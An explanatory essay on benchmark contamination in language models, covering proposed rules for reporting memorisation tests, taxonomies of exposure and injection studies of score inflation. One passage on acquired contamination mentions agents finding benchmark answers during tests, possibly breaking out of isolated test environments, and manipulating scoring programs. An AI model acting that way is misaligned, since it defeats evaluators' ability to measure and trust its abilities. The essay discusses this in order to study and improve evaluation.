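# Should AI Papers Report Memorisation Tests for Every Benchmark Dataset They Use?

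## Benchmarks, training data and the proposed reporting rule

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence models. Each task, together with its reference answer, is a test item. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks for language models (programs trained on very large collections of text to produce text), consists of 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Researchers use such scores to decide which methods work, and company executives quote them to shareholders. But a score is hard to interpret if the questions and answers may have been in the model's training data, and for most language models nobody outside the developer can search that data. Under one proposed reporting rule, a paper that gives a model's score on a public dataset should also give the result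 of a test of whether the model has memorised that dataset.

### What a score measures

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat benchmarks as measuring instruments, much like psychological or educational tests, with models as the test takers. What such an instrument delivers directly is only an average over its own items. Suppose a benchmark has n items with inputs xᵢ and reference answers yᵢ, and a metric ℓ that charges the model f for each wrong answer. The measured error is then

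R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

People usually want to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average error the model would make on new items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for inferring it from the error on those n items. The items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; they must be independent samples from a single distribution; and there must be enough of them.

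The first condition is the one at issue here. Suppose a model would answer 60% of new questions correctly, and it has memorised 30 of the 100 questions in a benchmark. It gets those 30 right and about 42 of the other 70, for a score of about 72. The extra 12 points are inflation, the part of a score that would vanish if the model's training data had not exposed it to the test items. The score alone does not distinguish this model from a better one that had never seen any of the questions. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, make the same point with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. An examiner could question the second student, but an outside evaluator usually cannot inspect what a model has seen.

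### From one party to two

For a long time the first condition was fairly easy to meet, because whoever designed the benchmark also supplied the training data. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research funder of the US military, made this arrangement standard in the late 1980s under the name Common Task Framework. It had funded translation and vision research for years on grand promises and wanted to measure progress. DARPA gave researchers a concrete problem and public training data, then tested their models on data it had withheld. MNIST, a 1998 benchmark of handwritten digits, has the same form, with a learning problem (identifying the digit), a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public ranking of results.

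*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a recipe in which researchers may do anything with the training set, and scores on the test set determine the ranking. Statistical theory prescribed locking the test set away, but researchers put test sets on the internet for everyone to use many times. The results still held up better than one might expect. Absolute scores did not carry over from one image dataset to another, but the ranking of models largely did. However, the training set in these contests was known.

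Language models ended that arrangement. Their developers train them on huge crawls of the web, and at the time of evaluation, in the essay's words, "we therefore don't know and can't control" what the model saw. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, describe a split between two parties. Developers choose the training data and often keep it private, while other people design the tests and often publish them. Very often a third person, a researcher who built neither the model nor the benchmark, uses both to study a question about translation or medical coding, for example.

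How much this researcher can inspect depends on the model. The developer of a closed model offers it only as a service and discloses neither its training data nor its weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer may still withhold the training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates the question of whether the training data is known from the question of whether the researcher has the weights, only the probabilities the model assigns to words, or only its text output. When the training data is secret, a researcher can run more kinds of test on an open-weight model than on a closed one, but still cannot search the data.

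Developers mostly describe their training data in general terms. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on openness, quotes Anthropic's description of the data behind its Claude 4 models: public information from the internet as of March 2025, non-public data from third parties, material from paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data the company generated itself. This list does not show whether a particular benchmark was in the training data.

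Many developers also state a training cutoff, the date after which they say they collected no more training data. According to *Dated Data* (2024), developers often provide this date instead of the data itself, which they withhold for competitive reasons. A cutoff seems useful because a test written after it should be new to the model. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model the company released on September 1, 2026. By contrast, *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs from models' behaviour, lists no developer-stated date for several models from Amazon and DeepSeek.

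A model may have seen data from after its stated knowledge cutoff. The same Anthropic page lists a cutoff of May 2026 for another model, Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic (2026) reports in that model's training-data summary that its web crawl collected data from March 2024 to July 2026. The two dates may well measure different things, but a researcher with a benchmark from June 2026 would conclude from the cutoff that the model cannot have seen it, and from the crawl dates that it might have. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers do not publish cutoff dates as a guarantee for evaluators, and that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. The release date is the safer bound, provided that the developer does not later change the weights or add newer information through the system prompt.

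### Three routes from test to training data

Zhang and colleagues name three ways in which test items reach a model. The most obvious is that benchmark makers post their data on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where a developer's crawler collects it along with everything else. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier audit that found the test portions of several benchmarks, copied from GitHub, in C4, a web corpus that developers have used to train several language models. OpenAI stated that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it dropped BIG-bench from the model's evaluation. Papers and online demonstrations also spread copies, because they often print test-like examples in full. As a simple defence, *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends putting the test data in a password-protected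 archive and publishing the password next to it, so that people can still open the file but an ordinary crawler collects nothing readable.

Encryption does not block the second route, in which the benchmark's makers built it from text that was already public. Some questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, are hidden, but the passages they refer to come from Wikipedia. Sometimes the public text also contains the answer. Reiter, in *I’m very worried about data contamination*, gives the example of XSum, where the task is to produce the first sentence of a BBC news article from the rest of it. A model that has memorised the article could get a perfect score whether or not it can summarise new ones. Angulo and colleagues describe the same problem in specialist fields, where a private benchmark of clinical genetics questions offers limited protection if its makers wrote the questions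 from published case reports.

The third route is evaluation itself. To test a closed model, a researcher has to send it the test questions, and the company that runs the service may keep them and train later models on them. Whether it may do so depends on how the researcher connects. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026 version), the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but by default does not train on what customers send through its API, the interface for programmers. OpenAI's *Your data* dates the API policy to March 1, 2023. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets users of its consumer plans choose whether the company may train on their chats, and exempts API and commercial use from the change.

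In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much test material had reached OpenAI this way. They collected papers from ChatGPT's first year, kept the 212 that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and checked whether the researchers had used the web interface, how many test items they had entered and from which datasets. In 90 of the papers (42%), the researchers had used the web interface. They had sent OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, including nearly all the samples from over half of those datasets. Some had included the correct answers in their prompts. These figures estimate how much test material OpenAI could have trained on, but nobody outside the company knows how much it did use. The figures could be too high, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had used the whole dataset when a paper did not give its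 sample size. They could also be too low, because they cover only published experiments. Balloccu and colleagues add that a developer would struggle to filter out such material, since researchers wrap the test items in instructions and sometimes alter the wording.

An unpleasant feature of all three routes is that a careful researcher cannot close them alone. Reiter imagines researcher A, who guards the test data scrupulously, and researcher B, who puts the same data on GitHub or pastes it into a chatbot. A's results suffer anyway. (A model with web access may also find the answers during the test, which is contamination of a different kind.)

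### Who could disclose what

Three parties could tell readers something about exposure, and each has different information. The model's developer has the training data and can run an overlap check, which searches the data for benchmark items. No one else can do this unless the developer releases the data. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) argued early on that the responsibility lies with developers. It asked them to document possible contamination, to let others scrutinise models and training data for it, and to build systems that keep users' inputs from causing it.

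A benchmark's makers know where its items came from and when they first appeared online. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) includes a checklist for makers, which recommends building and running contamination tests, keeping back a held-out set of items, and investigating whether common training corpora contain the source material. But most models tested on a benchmark do not exist yet when its makers finish their work, so the makers cannot vouch for those models or for how people run them.

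An author whose paper uses both a model and a benchmark usually has no access to the training data and no control over the benchmark's history. But the author does know which version of the model was run, on which date, through which interface and with what prompts. The author can also use a memorisation test to look for signs of exposure in the model's behaviour, for example by giving it the opening rows of a dataset and checking whether it continues with the next ones. Angulo and colleagues argue that some of the disclosure has to accompany the score, because a statement issued once with the benchmark cannot cover later runs. They also accept "unknown" as an honest entry. The roles can overlap, since a developer that publishes a report on its own model is also an author, as is a benchmark maker who tests models in the paper that introduces the benchmark.

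### The rule and its weaker versions

The proposed rule addresses authors. Stated exactly, it is this:

Any paper that reports a model's score on a public dataset should also report the result of testing whether the model has memorised that dataset.

Memorisation has to be tested separately for each model and dataset, so a paper that compares six models on ten datasets would have to report sixty results. The rule requires authors only to report these results, whether or not they show memorisation. As it stands, it lets authors choose the test and decide what counts as a positive result.

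The published proposal closest to the rule is that of Sainz and colleagues, whose subtitle calls for measuring contamination "for each Benchmark". They want better detection tools, a public registry of known cases, authors who use those tools, and peer reviewers who raise the issue. Their proposal is broader than the rule because it includes searches of training data where that data is open, but less strict because it encourages authors rather than obliging them. The more recent *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) covers a narrower area but favours compulsion, recommending that regulatory guidance for high-stakes AI systems require behavioural tests for contamination and standardised disclosure of how the evaluation was done.

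The least demanding alternative would require authors only to discuss the risk in words. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers, includes such a discussion. It concedes that models may have read some of the papers in training, but argues that the questions require reasoning across a long document. It also points out that newer models do not score steadily higher, as would be expected if memorisation were the main driver. Its precautions include rewriting the questions and testing only on papers from 2024. Readers learn what the authors considered, but the argument from newer models is rather weak, since models of different ages differ in much besides exposure to the papers.

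A middle version of the rule would require a test only for the datasets that support a paper's main claim. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) was similarly selective, though among outputs rather than datasets. It tested for leakage in the Python code that GPT-4 had written with the best-performing prompting technique, using a tool that scores the structural similarity of two programs. The paper also reports that its experiments used only the API and concludes that there was no risk of leakage through user interactions. That conclusion is sound for the paper's own queries but does not cover what other people may have typed into ChatGPT. The full rule would require a test for every dataset, which would remove authors' discretion over what to test.

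The last version moves the duty to developers. Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer who publishes results on public test sets should release the training data, publish statistics on train-test overlap (how much text the training data shares with the benchmark), or do both. They compare this to the norm in statistics of reporting a confidence interval with an estimate. This version is weaker in that it requires nothing of ordinary authors, but it would produce more direct evidence than any test by outsiders, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a useful check with serious limitations. The duty covers only benchmarks on which the developer reports results, so an author who tries the model on another dataset would still have nothing to cite unless the developer had released the training data.

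People disagree about the full rule mainly because they disagree about what a memorisation test can establish. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that such tests found almost no sign of memorisation on Adult and Titanic, although its authors had expected to find it because both datasets are so widely copied. Supporters of the rule prefer imperfect evidence to none, while critics fear that readers will treat a negative result as proof that a model has not memorised the dataset.

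## What counts as contamination

Supporters and critics of memorisation tests often use the word "contamination" for three different things. The first is exposure, which means that the training data contained a test item or something close to it. The second is memorisation, which means that the trained model can reproduce or recognise the material. The third is inflation, which is the extra points that exposure adds to the score. An overlap check can show exposure and a memorisation test can show memorisation, but readers of a score usually want to know about inflation.

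### How the three come apart

A model can be trained on an item and keep no detectable memory of it. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers on detection. Several experiments it cites found that models reproduce a training text word for word only after training on it repeatedly. Larger models do so more readily, and giving a model a longer passage to continue also helps. Some of the paper's own tests of whether a text was in a model's pretraining data (the data used in the first and largest stage of training) did about as well as random guessing. A memorisation test may therefore miss a benchmark that appeared only once in a huge web crawl.

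Memorisation also doesn't have to raise the score. The model in the earlier example had memorised 30 questions, but it would have answered about 18 of them correctly anyway, so only the other 12 inflated its score. If it could have answered all 30 without memorising them, its score would not have been inflated at all, yet a memorisation test would have given the same result. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a real case in which models seem to have remembered something that earns no points by itself, the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. In the TS-Guessing method, a researcher hides one of the wrong options and has the model fill the gap. Commercial models supplied the exact missing option with high accuracy, which strongly suggests that they had memorised the question.

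Benchmark scores can also be inflated without any memory of the original wording. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test items, and its performance rose to the level of GPT-4. There is little reason to expect such a model to recite the items in their original wording.

Some researchers avoid these complications by defining contamination by its effect. ConStat, a method described in *LastingBench* (2025), compares a model's performance on a benchmark with its performance on a reference benchmark, and counts artificially high performance as contamination only if it does not generalise. This definition captures what readers care about, but it would treat a benchmark the model had seen in full as uncontaminated if the exposure did not raise the score. The result also depends on the choice of reference benchmark. Angulo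 and colleagues still focus on how information reaches the model, but they count prior access as contamination only when it lets the model achieve the score by some means other than the claimed ability. Whether a given exposure is contamination therefore depends on the claim being made.

### Exposure of an item and of a dataset

Fu and colleagues give exposure a formal definition. Let D_M be the training data of a model M, and let b(x, x′) be a function that equals 1 if two pieces of text count as the same and 0 if they do not. For a test item x,

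f(M, x) = 1 if there is an x′ ∈ D_M with b(x, x′) = 1, and f(M, x) = 0 otherwise.

A dataset D can then stand in three relations to the model:

- D is fully exposed if f(M, x) = 1 for every x ∈ D.
- D is partially exposed if f(M, x) = 1 for at least one x ∈ D.
- D is clean if f(M, x) = 0 for every x ∈ D.

Fu and colleagues write "contaminated" where "exposed" stands here, although their definitions concern only what is in the training data.

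*The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports a case of full exposure. T4, a training corpus for language models that make predictions from tables, contained all 753 evaluation rows of a dataset on women's participation in the labour force, each with the value that the model had to predict. Some column names differed slightly ("k618" in one source, "kids618" in the other), so a search that required identical names would have missed the match.

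Partial exposure is a much looser definition, since a model meets it whether it has seen one of MMLU's 14,042 questions or all but one. The share of exposed items, (1/n) Σ f(M, xᵢ), would be more useful to a reader. But it still doesn't show whether the training data included the answer along with the question, because x is just a string of words.

The result also depends on b, which Fu and colleagues leave to the researcher because developers remove duplicates, filter and clean their data, so models learn from slightly different versions of the same dataset. A strict b misses reworded items, while a loose one matches texts that have little to do with the benchmark. Two researchers could search the same corpus, disagree about whether it contains a benchmark, and both be right by their own definitions. *TRACER* (2026), a method for programming tasks, replaces the yes-or-no judgement with four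 labels. It compares every test task with every training task, discards clearly unrelated pairs, and has a language model label the rest. It then drops generic tasks because they would exaggerate contamination.

Since f takes the model as an argument, a dataset can be clean only for a particular model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the next web crawl may contaminate a benchmark that passes every check today.

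### Five types, sorted by remedy

So far, exposure has meant that the training data contained something resembling the item, but information about the answer can also reach a model in other ways. A remedy for one may not work for another, so Angulo and colleagues sort contamination by which remedies fail against it. They distinguish five types. Four occur in training, when the model may learn about the item itself, the evidence behind it, a later event that settled its answer, or the general pattern that many such items share. In the fifth, the information arrives during the test.

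| Type | What reaches the model | Remedy | Earlier remedy that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any form | Keep the items private; remove items and answers from the training data | None |
| Derivative | The source material behind the item | Track where items come from; write questions that need several sources | Keeping the items private |
| Temporal | The outcome that settled the answer | Use only questions still open at the training cutoff; split items by date | Tracking sources, since all of them may predate the outcome |
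| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | Test altered versions of the items; generate fresh ones with a published procedure | Writing new items after the cutoff |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Clean and isolate the test environment; read the transcripts | Every remedy on the training side |

Direct contamination is the familiar case in which a crawler collects a public benchmark with its answers. The taxonomy's central claim is that a private test set protects against only this type.

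Derivative contamination occurs when a model's training data contains a benchmark's sources but not the benchmark itself, as with XSum and the BBC articles it was built from. Such a benchmark is already contaminated when it is finished. Questions that can't be answered from a single source offer some protection, because the model has to combine information.

Temporal contamination can affect even a newly written benchmark question. Suppose a question asks the model to predict, from older evidence, which gene causes a disease. If the developer collected training data after scientists had identified the gene, the model can recall the answer. A search for text shared by the question and the training data would find nothing. Avoiding this problem requires knowing the training cutoff, which outsiders usually have to take on trust.

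Distributional contamination is the most debatable of the five types. The items are new and private, but the training data contained so many others of the same form that the model can follow the pattern without reasoning. Angulo and colleagues cite work on newly written mathematical word problems, in which models with high scores often failed once researchers changed the names or numbers or inserted an irrelevant clause. They set no threshold for this type. Instead, the evaluator should decide before scoring which alterations leave the tested ability unchanged, then report scores on both the original and altered items, with uncertainty intervals. A gap between the two scores is evidence of distributional contamination only if it exceeds chance variation, and even then it is not proof.

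It is unclear whether this should count as contamination. If the new items come from the same source as all the others, and the model has not seen them, they can meet all three of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for inferring expected error. The score is then a fair estimate of how the model would do on further items of that form, but it does not support the broader claim that the model can reason about mathematics. Angulo and colleagues accept much of this. They say that distributional contamination leaves no sign of inflation but changes what the score measures, and that it is hard to separate from the general question of whether a benchmark measures the intended ability.

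Acquired contamination concerns agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. A coding agent may find the correct fix in the version history of the software it is repairing, or find the benchmark and its answers while searching the web. Using new test items does not help, because "a benchmark generated in the morning is acquirable that evening". A sufficiently capable agent might also break out of an isolated test environment. Evaluators can monitor for this but cannot reliably prevent it. Angulo and colleagues exclude cases where a model manipulates the scoring program, because the model then learns nothing about the answer and the remedy is a better scorer.

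They argue that the five types cover every way answer information can reach a model. That seems right for the space as they define it, but they have not yet tried the taxonomy on a broad set of documented cases. Two outside coders who applied it also often disagreed about when the acquired type was relevant.

### Sorting by form of overlap

Nourbakhsh, Sirjani and colleagues (2026) use a review of 55 studies to develop a different scheme, the Contamination Transparency Card, which documents a benchmark at its release. As Angulo and colleagues describe it, the Card sorts contamination into four tiers by the form of the overlap between benchmark and training data. Exact overlap means the item and its answer appear in the training data word for word, or nearly so. *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination* (2025) gives the example of an instruction, with the same wording in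 the training data and the test, to write a Python function that checks whether a number is prime. Syntactic overlap means the surface of the item has changed, for example through paraphrase or shuffling. Semantic overlap covers translations and reformulations that keep the meaning, so one could map them back to the original. Task-level overlap means the benchmark and training data share only the format or the pattern of reasoning.

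The two schemes are compatible. Exact, syntactic and semantic overlap are all direct contamination in the five-type taxonomy, and task-level overlap is distributional. The Card has no category for derivative, temporal or acquired contamination, because none of these requires overlap with the item. The Card seems more useful to someone searching for overlap, since the form of the overlap determines which search will work. The five types are more useful to a reader of a score who wants to know which problems remain after a given precaution.

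### Hard cases

Developers mostly look for overlap by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. Zhang and colleagues note that this misses paraphrases, summaries and translations. Angulo and colleagues use a different criterion, which is whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. By this criterion, a reworded copy of a test item published on a website is direct contamination, whether or not an n-gram search finds it, because keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the copy.

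The same test gives a less clear result for translation. If someone translates an English test item into Hindi and the translation enters the training data, the English benchmark has suffered direct contamination. *TRUCE* (2024) raises the opposite case, in which the benchmark is the translation and the training data contains the English original. The model may still recover the answer by transferring it between languages. Keeping the Hindi version private would not have prevented this, and the Hindi item derives from the English one, so by the rule the case looks derivative. Angulo and colleagues list translated items under direct contamination but do not discuss this opposite case. The difference matters in practice because a team that translates a public benchmark gains little by keeping the translation private.

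A private test written from public case reports has derivative contamination if it is used to show that a model can diagnose patients from the evidence, because a model trained on the reports could recall the diagnosis instead. A hospital that wants help with patients nobody has written about needs a model that can diagnose from the evidence. The test is not contaminated if it is used only to show that the model knows the clinical literature, since the model is supposed to have learned from those reports.

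Many benchmarks have a training portion and a test portion, and developers may legitimately train on the training portion. Sainz and colleagues judge most harshly the case where a developer trains a model on the test portion and then evaluates it on the same benchmark. If D includes both portions, D is partially exposed as soon as the developer uses the training portion, even if every test item is clean. The formal definition should therefore cover only the items used to compute the score. Legitimate training still matters to readers, because when only one of two models has trained on a task, the difference in their scores may reflect that training more than the models themselves. It is often unclear whether such training took place. Zhang and colleagues observe that models go through several stages of training on different datasets, and that developers' public reports often fail to capture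 this.

Some matches between a benchmark and a training corpus are little evidence that a model has seen the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues compared a range of benchmarks with The Pile, an openly available training corpus, and sorted the shared runs of text into four kinds. The worrying kind is question leakage, in which the core of a question seems to be in the corpus, such as a long alternating sum from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The other three are quotations from news, books, songs, laws or Wikipedia; multi-word identifiers, such as the full name of a camera lens or a US district court; and common phrases. For example, APPS, a set of programming tasks, shares with The Pile the alphabet written out as a list of letters, which doesn't show that a model has seen APPS. HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, shares the number words from zero to nine.

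Other common phrases are harder to dismiss. One match with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, is a stock opening about which option "could be a complete and accurate list". The match suggests that The Pile contains LSAT questions or similar ones, but not that it contains this question. Programmers set the prime-number task so often that the same words could appear in the training data without anyone having copied a benchmark. Fu and colleagues would still count this as exposure, since the origin of x′ does not matter under their definition. But a model that learned to check for primes from ordinary programming lessons has learned to program, and *TRACER* would presumably filter out such a task as generic.

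A benchmark of factual recall measures memory. Zhang and colleagues found that Wikifact, a test of factual knowledge, shares text with Wikipedia pages in The Pile, including one about swimming at the 1896 Olympics. Training on Wikipedia is not contamination if the claim is that a model knows what is in Wikipedia. But training on the benchmark's own questions and answers can be. Suppose a benchmark uses a sample of 1,000 facts to estimate what share of a million facts a model knows. A model that was also trained on the benchmark's questions and answers will know those 1,000 facts unusually well, so the estimate will be too high.

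### What a memorisation test could detect

Memorisation tests are most likely to detect direct contamination when the training data contains exact copies of the benchmark items, and those copies appear often enough for the model to memorise them. The tests are less likely to detect paraphrases and translations. A test that gives the model the start of an item and checks for the original continuation may find nothing even if the model has learned the answer. A test that masks a key detail, such as a name or a number, depends less on the wording and might do better.

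Memorisation tests can detect only some derivative contamination. XSum's items are pieces of published articles, so a model that has memorised an article can continue the item. But if the benchmark makers wrote a clinical question in their own words from a case report, the test would be negative even if the model knew the report well. A researcher could test whether the model had memorised the report, but would need to know which report it was, and the proposed rule requires testing only the benchmark.

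In temporal contamination, the model has learned an outcome but has no text of the item to reproduce. A researcher can ask it for the outcome directly, but that tests world knowledge. Altered items are the appropriate check for distributional contamination, because the model may never have been trained on any of the originals.

A memorisation test can correctly detect memorised text without showing contamination. A model may have memorised rows from a dataset's training portion because it was allowed to train on them, and memorising Wikipedia sentences does not invalidate a test of factual knowledge. Completing a stock phrase is weak evidence that the model has seen the dataset at all. Researchers can reduce these errors by drawing prompts from the test portion and choosing passages that a model could not easily guess.

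*EvalSafetyGap* concludes that no single detection method covers every type of contamination. A memorisation test is the wrong way to check for acquired contamination, because the model gets the answer while taking the benchmark, and the answer need not be in its weights. The evidence is usually in the record of what the agent searched for and opened, which the evaluator can read without access to the training data.

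## How much exposure changes scores

The proposed rule is worth adopting only if exposure changes scores enough to mislead readers. Measuring the inflation requires comparing a model with the same model trained without the exposure, which nobody can do for a finished model. In an injection study, researchers set up the comparison themselves. They deliberately add test items to one model's training data and train a second model without them, or they train a single model on a random selection of the items and use the rest for comparison.

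This design rules out the possibility that the exposed items were simply easier. But training a model from scratch is expensive, so most of the models in these studies are far smaller than the ones people use.

### Exact copies of test items

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on web text. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, inserted some of them between 4 and 144 times, and held back 10,000. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. This is the "Chinchilla" amount, which a well-known scaling law recommends for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

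| Model size | Held-back items | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the accuracy of the 774-million-parameter model by more than 15 points. Bordt and colleagues extrapolate that one copy could add as much as 3 points, even though one copy of 10,000 questions would make up only about 0.003% of that model's training text. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested single copies directly, in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. One copy raised accuracy on the PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA benchmarks.

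*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied MATH, a benchmark on which the model has to write out a solution rather than choose from a few options. The researchers trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems. With 10 copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models trained on no copies, and at around 100 copies they jumped to near the maximum. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. It also shrank when they raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, because one wrong token can stop the model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. These models were too small to solve competition problems without memorising them, so the study measured recitation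 and could not show how exposure combines with real ability.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested larger models by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. Each of the 2,048 database and programming tasks listed four possible values, and the right one depended on an arbitrary association that the model could not work out from the task. Singh trained one adapter on the associations for half of the tasks and a second on the rest, so every task had a result with exposure and one without. Each training record appeared 32 times. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing, and exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points.

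Singh's design gives unusually clear evidence that exposure changes scores, but the sizes of the effects are a poor guide to ordinary benchmarks, where a model could answer some of the exposed questions without having seen them. Singh also chose the temperature and the strength of the adapters separately for each combination of model and task type.

Paraphrasing the tasks left the effects in Singh's study almost unchanged (3.2 to 10.3 points) but eliminated those on MATH in the other study. This is probably because Singh's paraphrased tasks still contained the key linked to the answer, so the model had to recall only one short association. A model that has memorised a MATH solution has to reproduce all of it.

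### Same meaning, different words

Training on test items also teaches a model about the task in general, and that benefit is easy to mistake for memory of the items. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, separated the two effects in GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. They gave it extra training either on test items or on an equal number of other items from the same dataset, then fine-tuned it on the dataset's training portion. On three summarisation datasets the two versions mostly scored about the same, which suggests that the extra training gave the model more practice at summarising than knowledge of the test. With only three runs per setting, however, they could not have detected a small difference. Practice cannot explain the gaps in the table above, because the held-back questions came from the same seven benchmarks as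 the inserted ones.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked at training items that match a test item in content but not in wording. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written function that did the same. Olmo 3's training data is public, and they searched 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later data. Every MBPP item had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. None of the published filtering methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs on its own.

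They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on the original items from both halves. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where they tried several kinds of rewording.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Reworded copies: trained half / other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 |
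| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP (Python tasks) | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so the model had learned something about MuSR stories in general rather than the individual items. Training on texts that were only similar barely helped. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked reasoning in the training examples, which may account for part of the gain. On ZebraLogic, rewording the items removed the benefit or lowered the score, though Olmo 3 had seen about half of that test set before the experiment. Training on reworded MBPP items also raised the model's HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, which looks more like better programming than an inflated score.

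Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a realistic rate of duplication, which they estimated from MBPP at about 4 in 10,000 training examples for any given test item. At that rate, duplicates of half of MuSR made up 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than versions fine-tuned without the duplicates. The exposure was simulated, since the searched Olmo data contained no duplicates of MuSR. More than half of Olmo's gap arose because the score of the version without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

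As with distributional contamination, whether a gain on unseen items counts as inflation depends on what the score is claimed to show. The MuSR gain probably overstates the model's ability to reason, and a memorisation test would be unlikely to reveal that.

### When exposure fades

Critics of the rule can cite evidence that models forget test items. Developers now train many models well past the Chinchilla amount (Llama 3 70B on more than ten times as much), and Bordt and colleagues found that the extra text weakens the effect of exposure. For their 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies of a question raised scores by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount but had no measurable effect at fifteen times. In another experiment, they inserted all the copies during one early stretch of training and then continued with clean text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of clean text, the model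 scored no higher even on questions inserted 144 times than on questions that were never inserted.

They saw the same tendency in a larger model. They inserted four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, and the other two benchmarks showed no significant difference. For the gain to disappear, however, the later training text has to be new. When they trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage levelled off above zero.

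Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ the strength of the decay, then by step t₂ the direct contribution of an update made at step t₁ has shrunk by the factor

w = ∏ (1 − γᵢλ), for i from t₁ + 1 to t₂.

Models in the experiments forgot test items faster than w fell, so Bordt and colleagues treat w as a cautious estimate of how much a model retains. From w, they conclude that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This offers little reassurance about a benchmark that appeared in the remaining 90% of Llama 3 405B's data.

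The effect of copies lasts longer when they are spread throughout training. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount. Four copies added about 1 point, but 144 copies still added 19 points.

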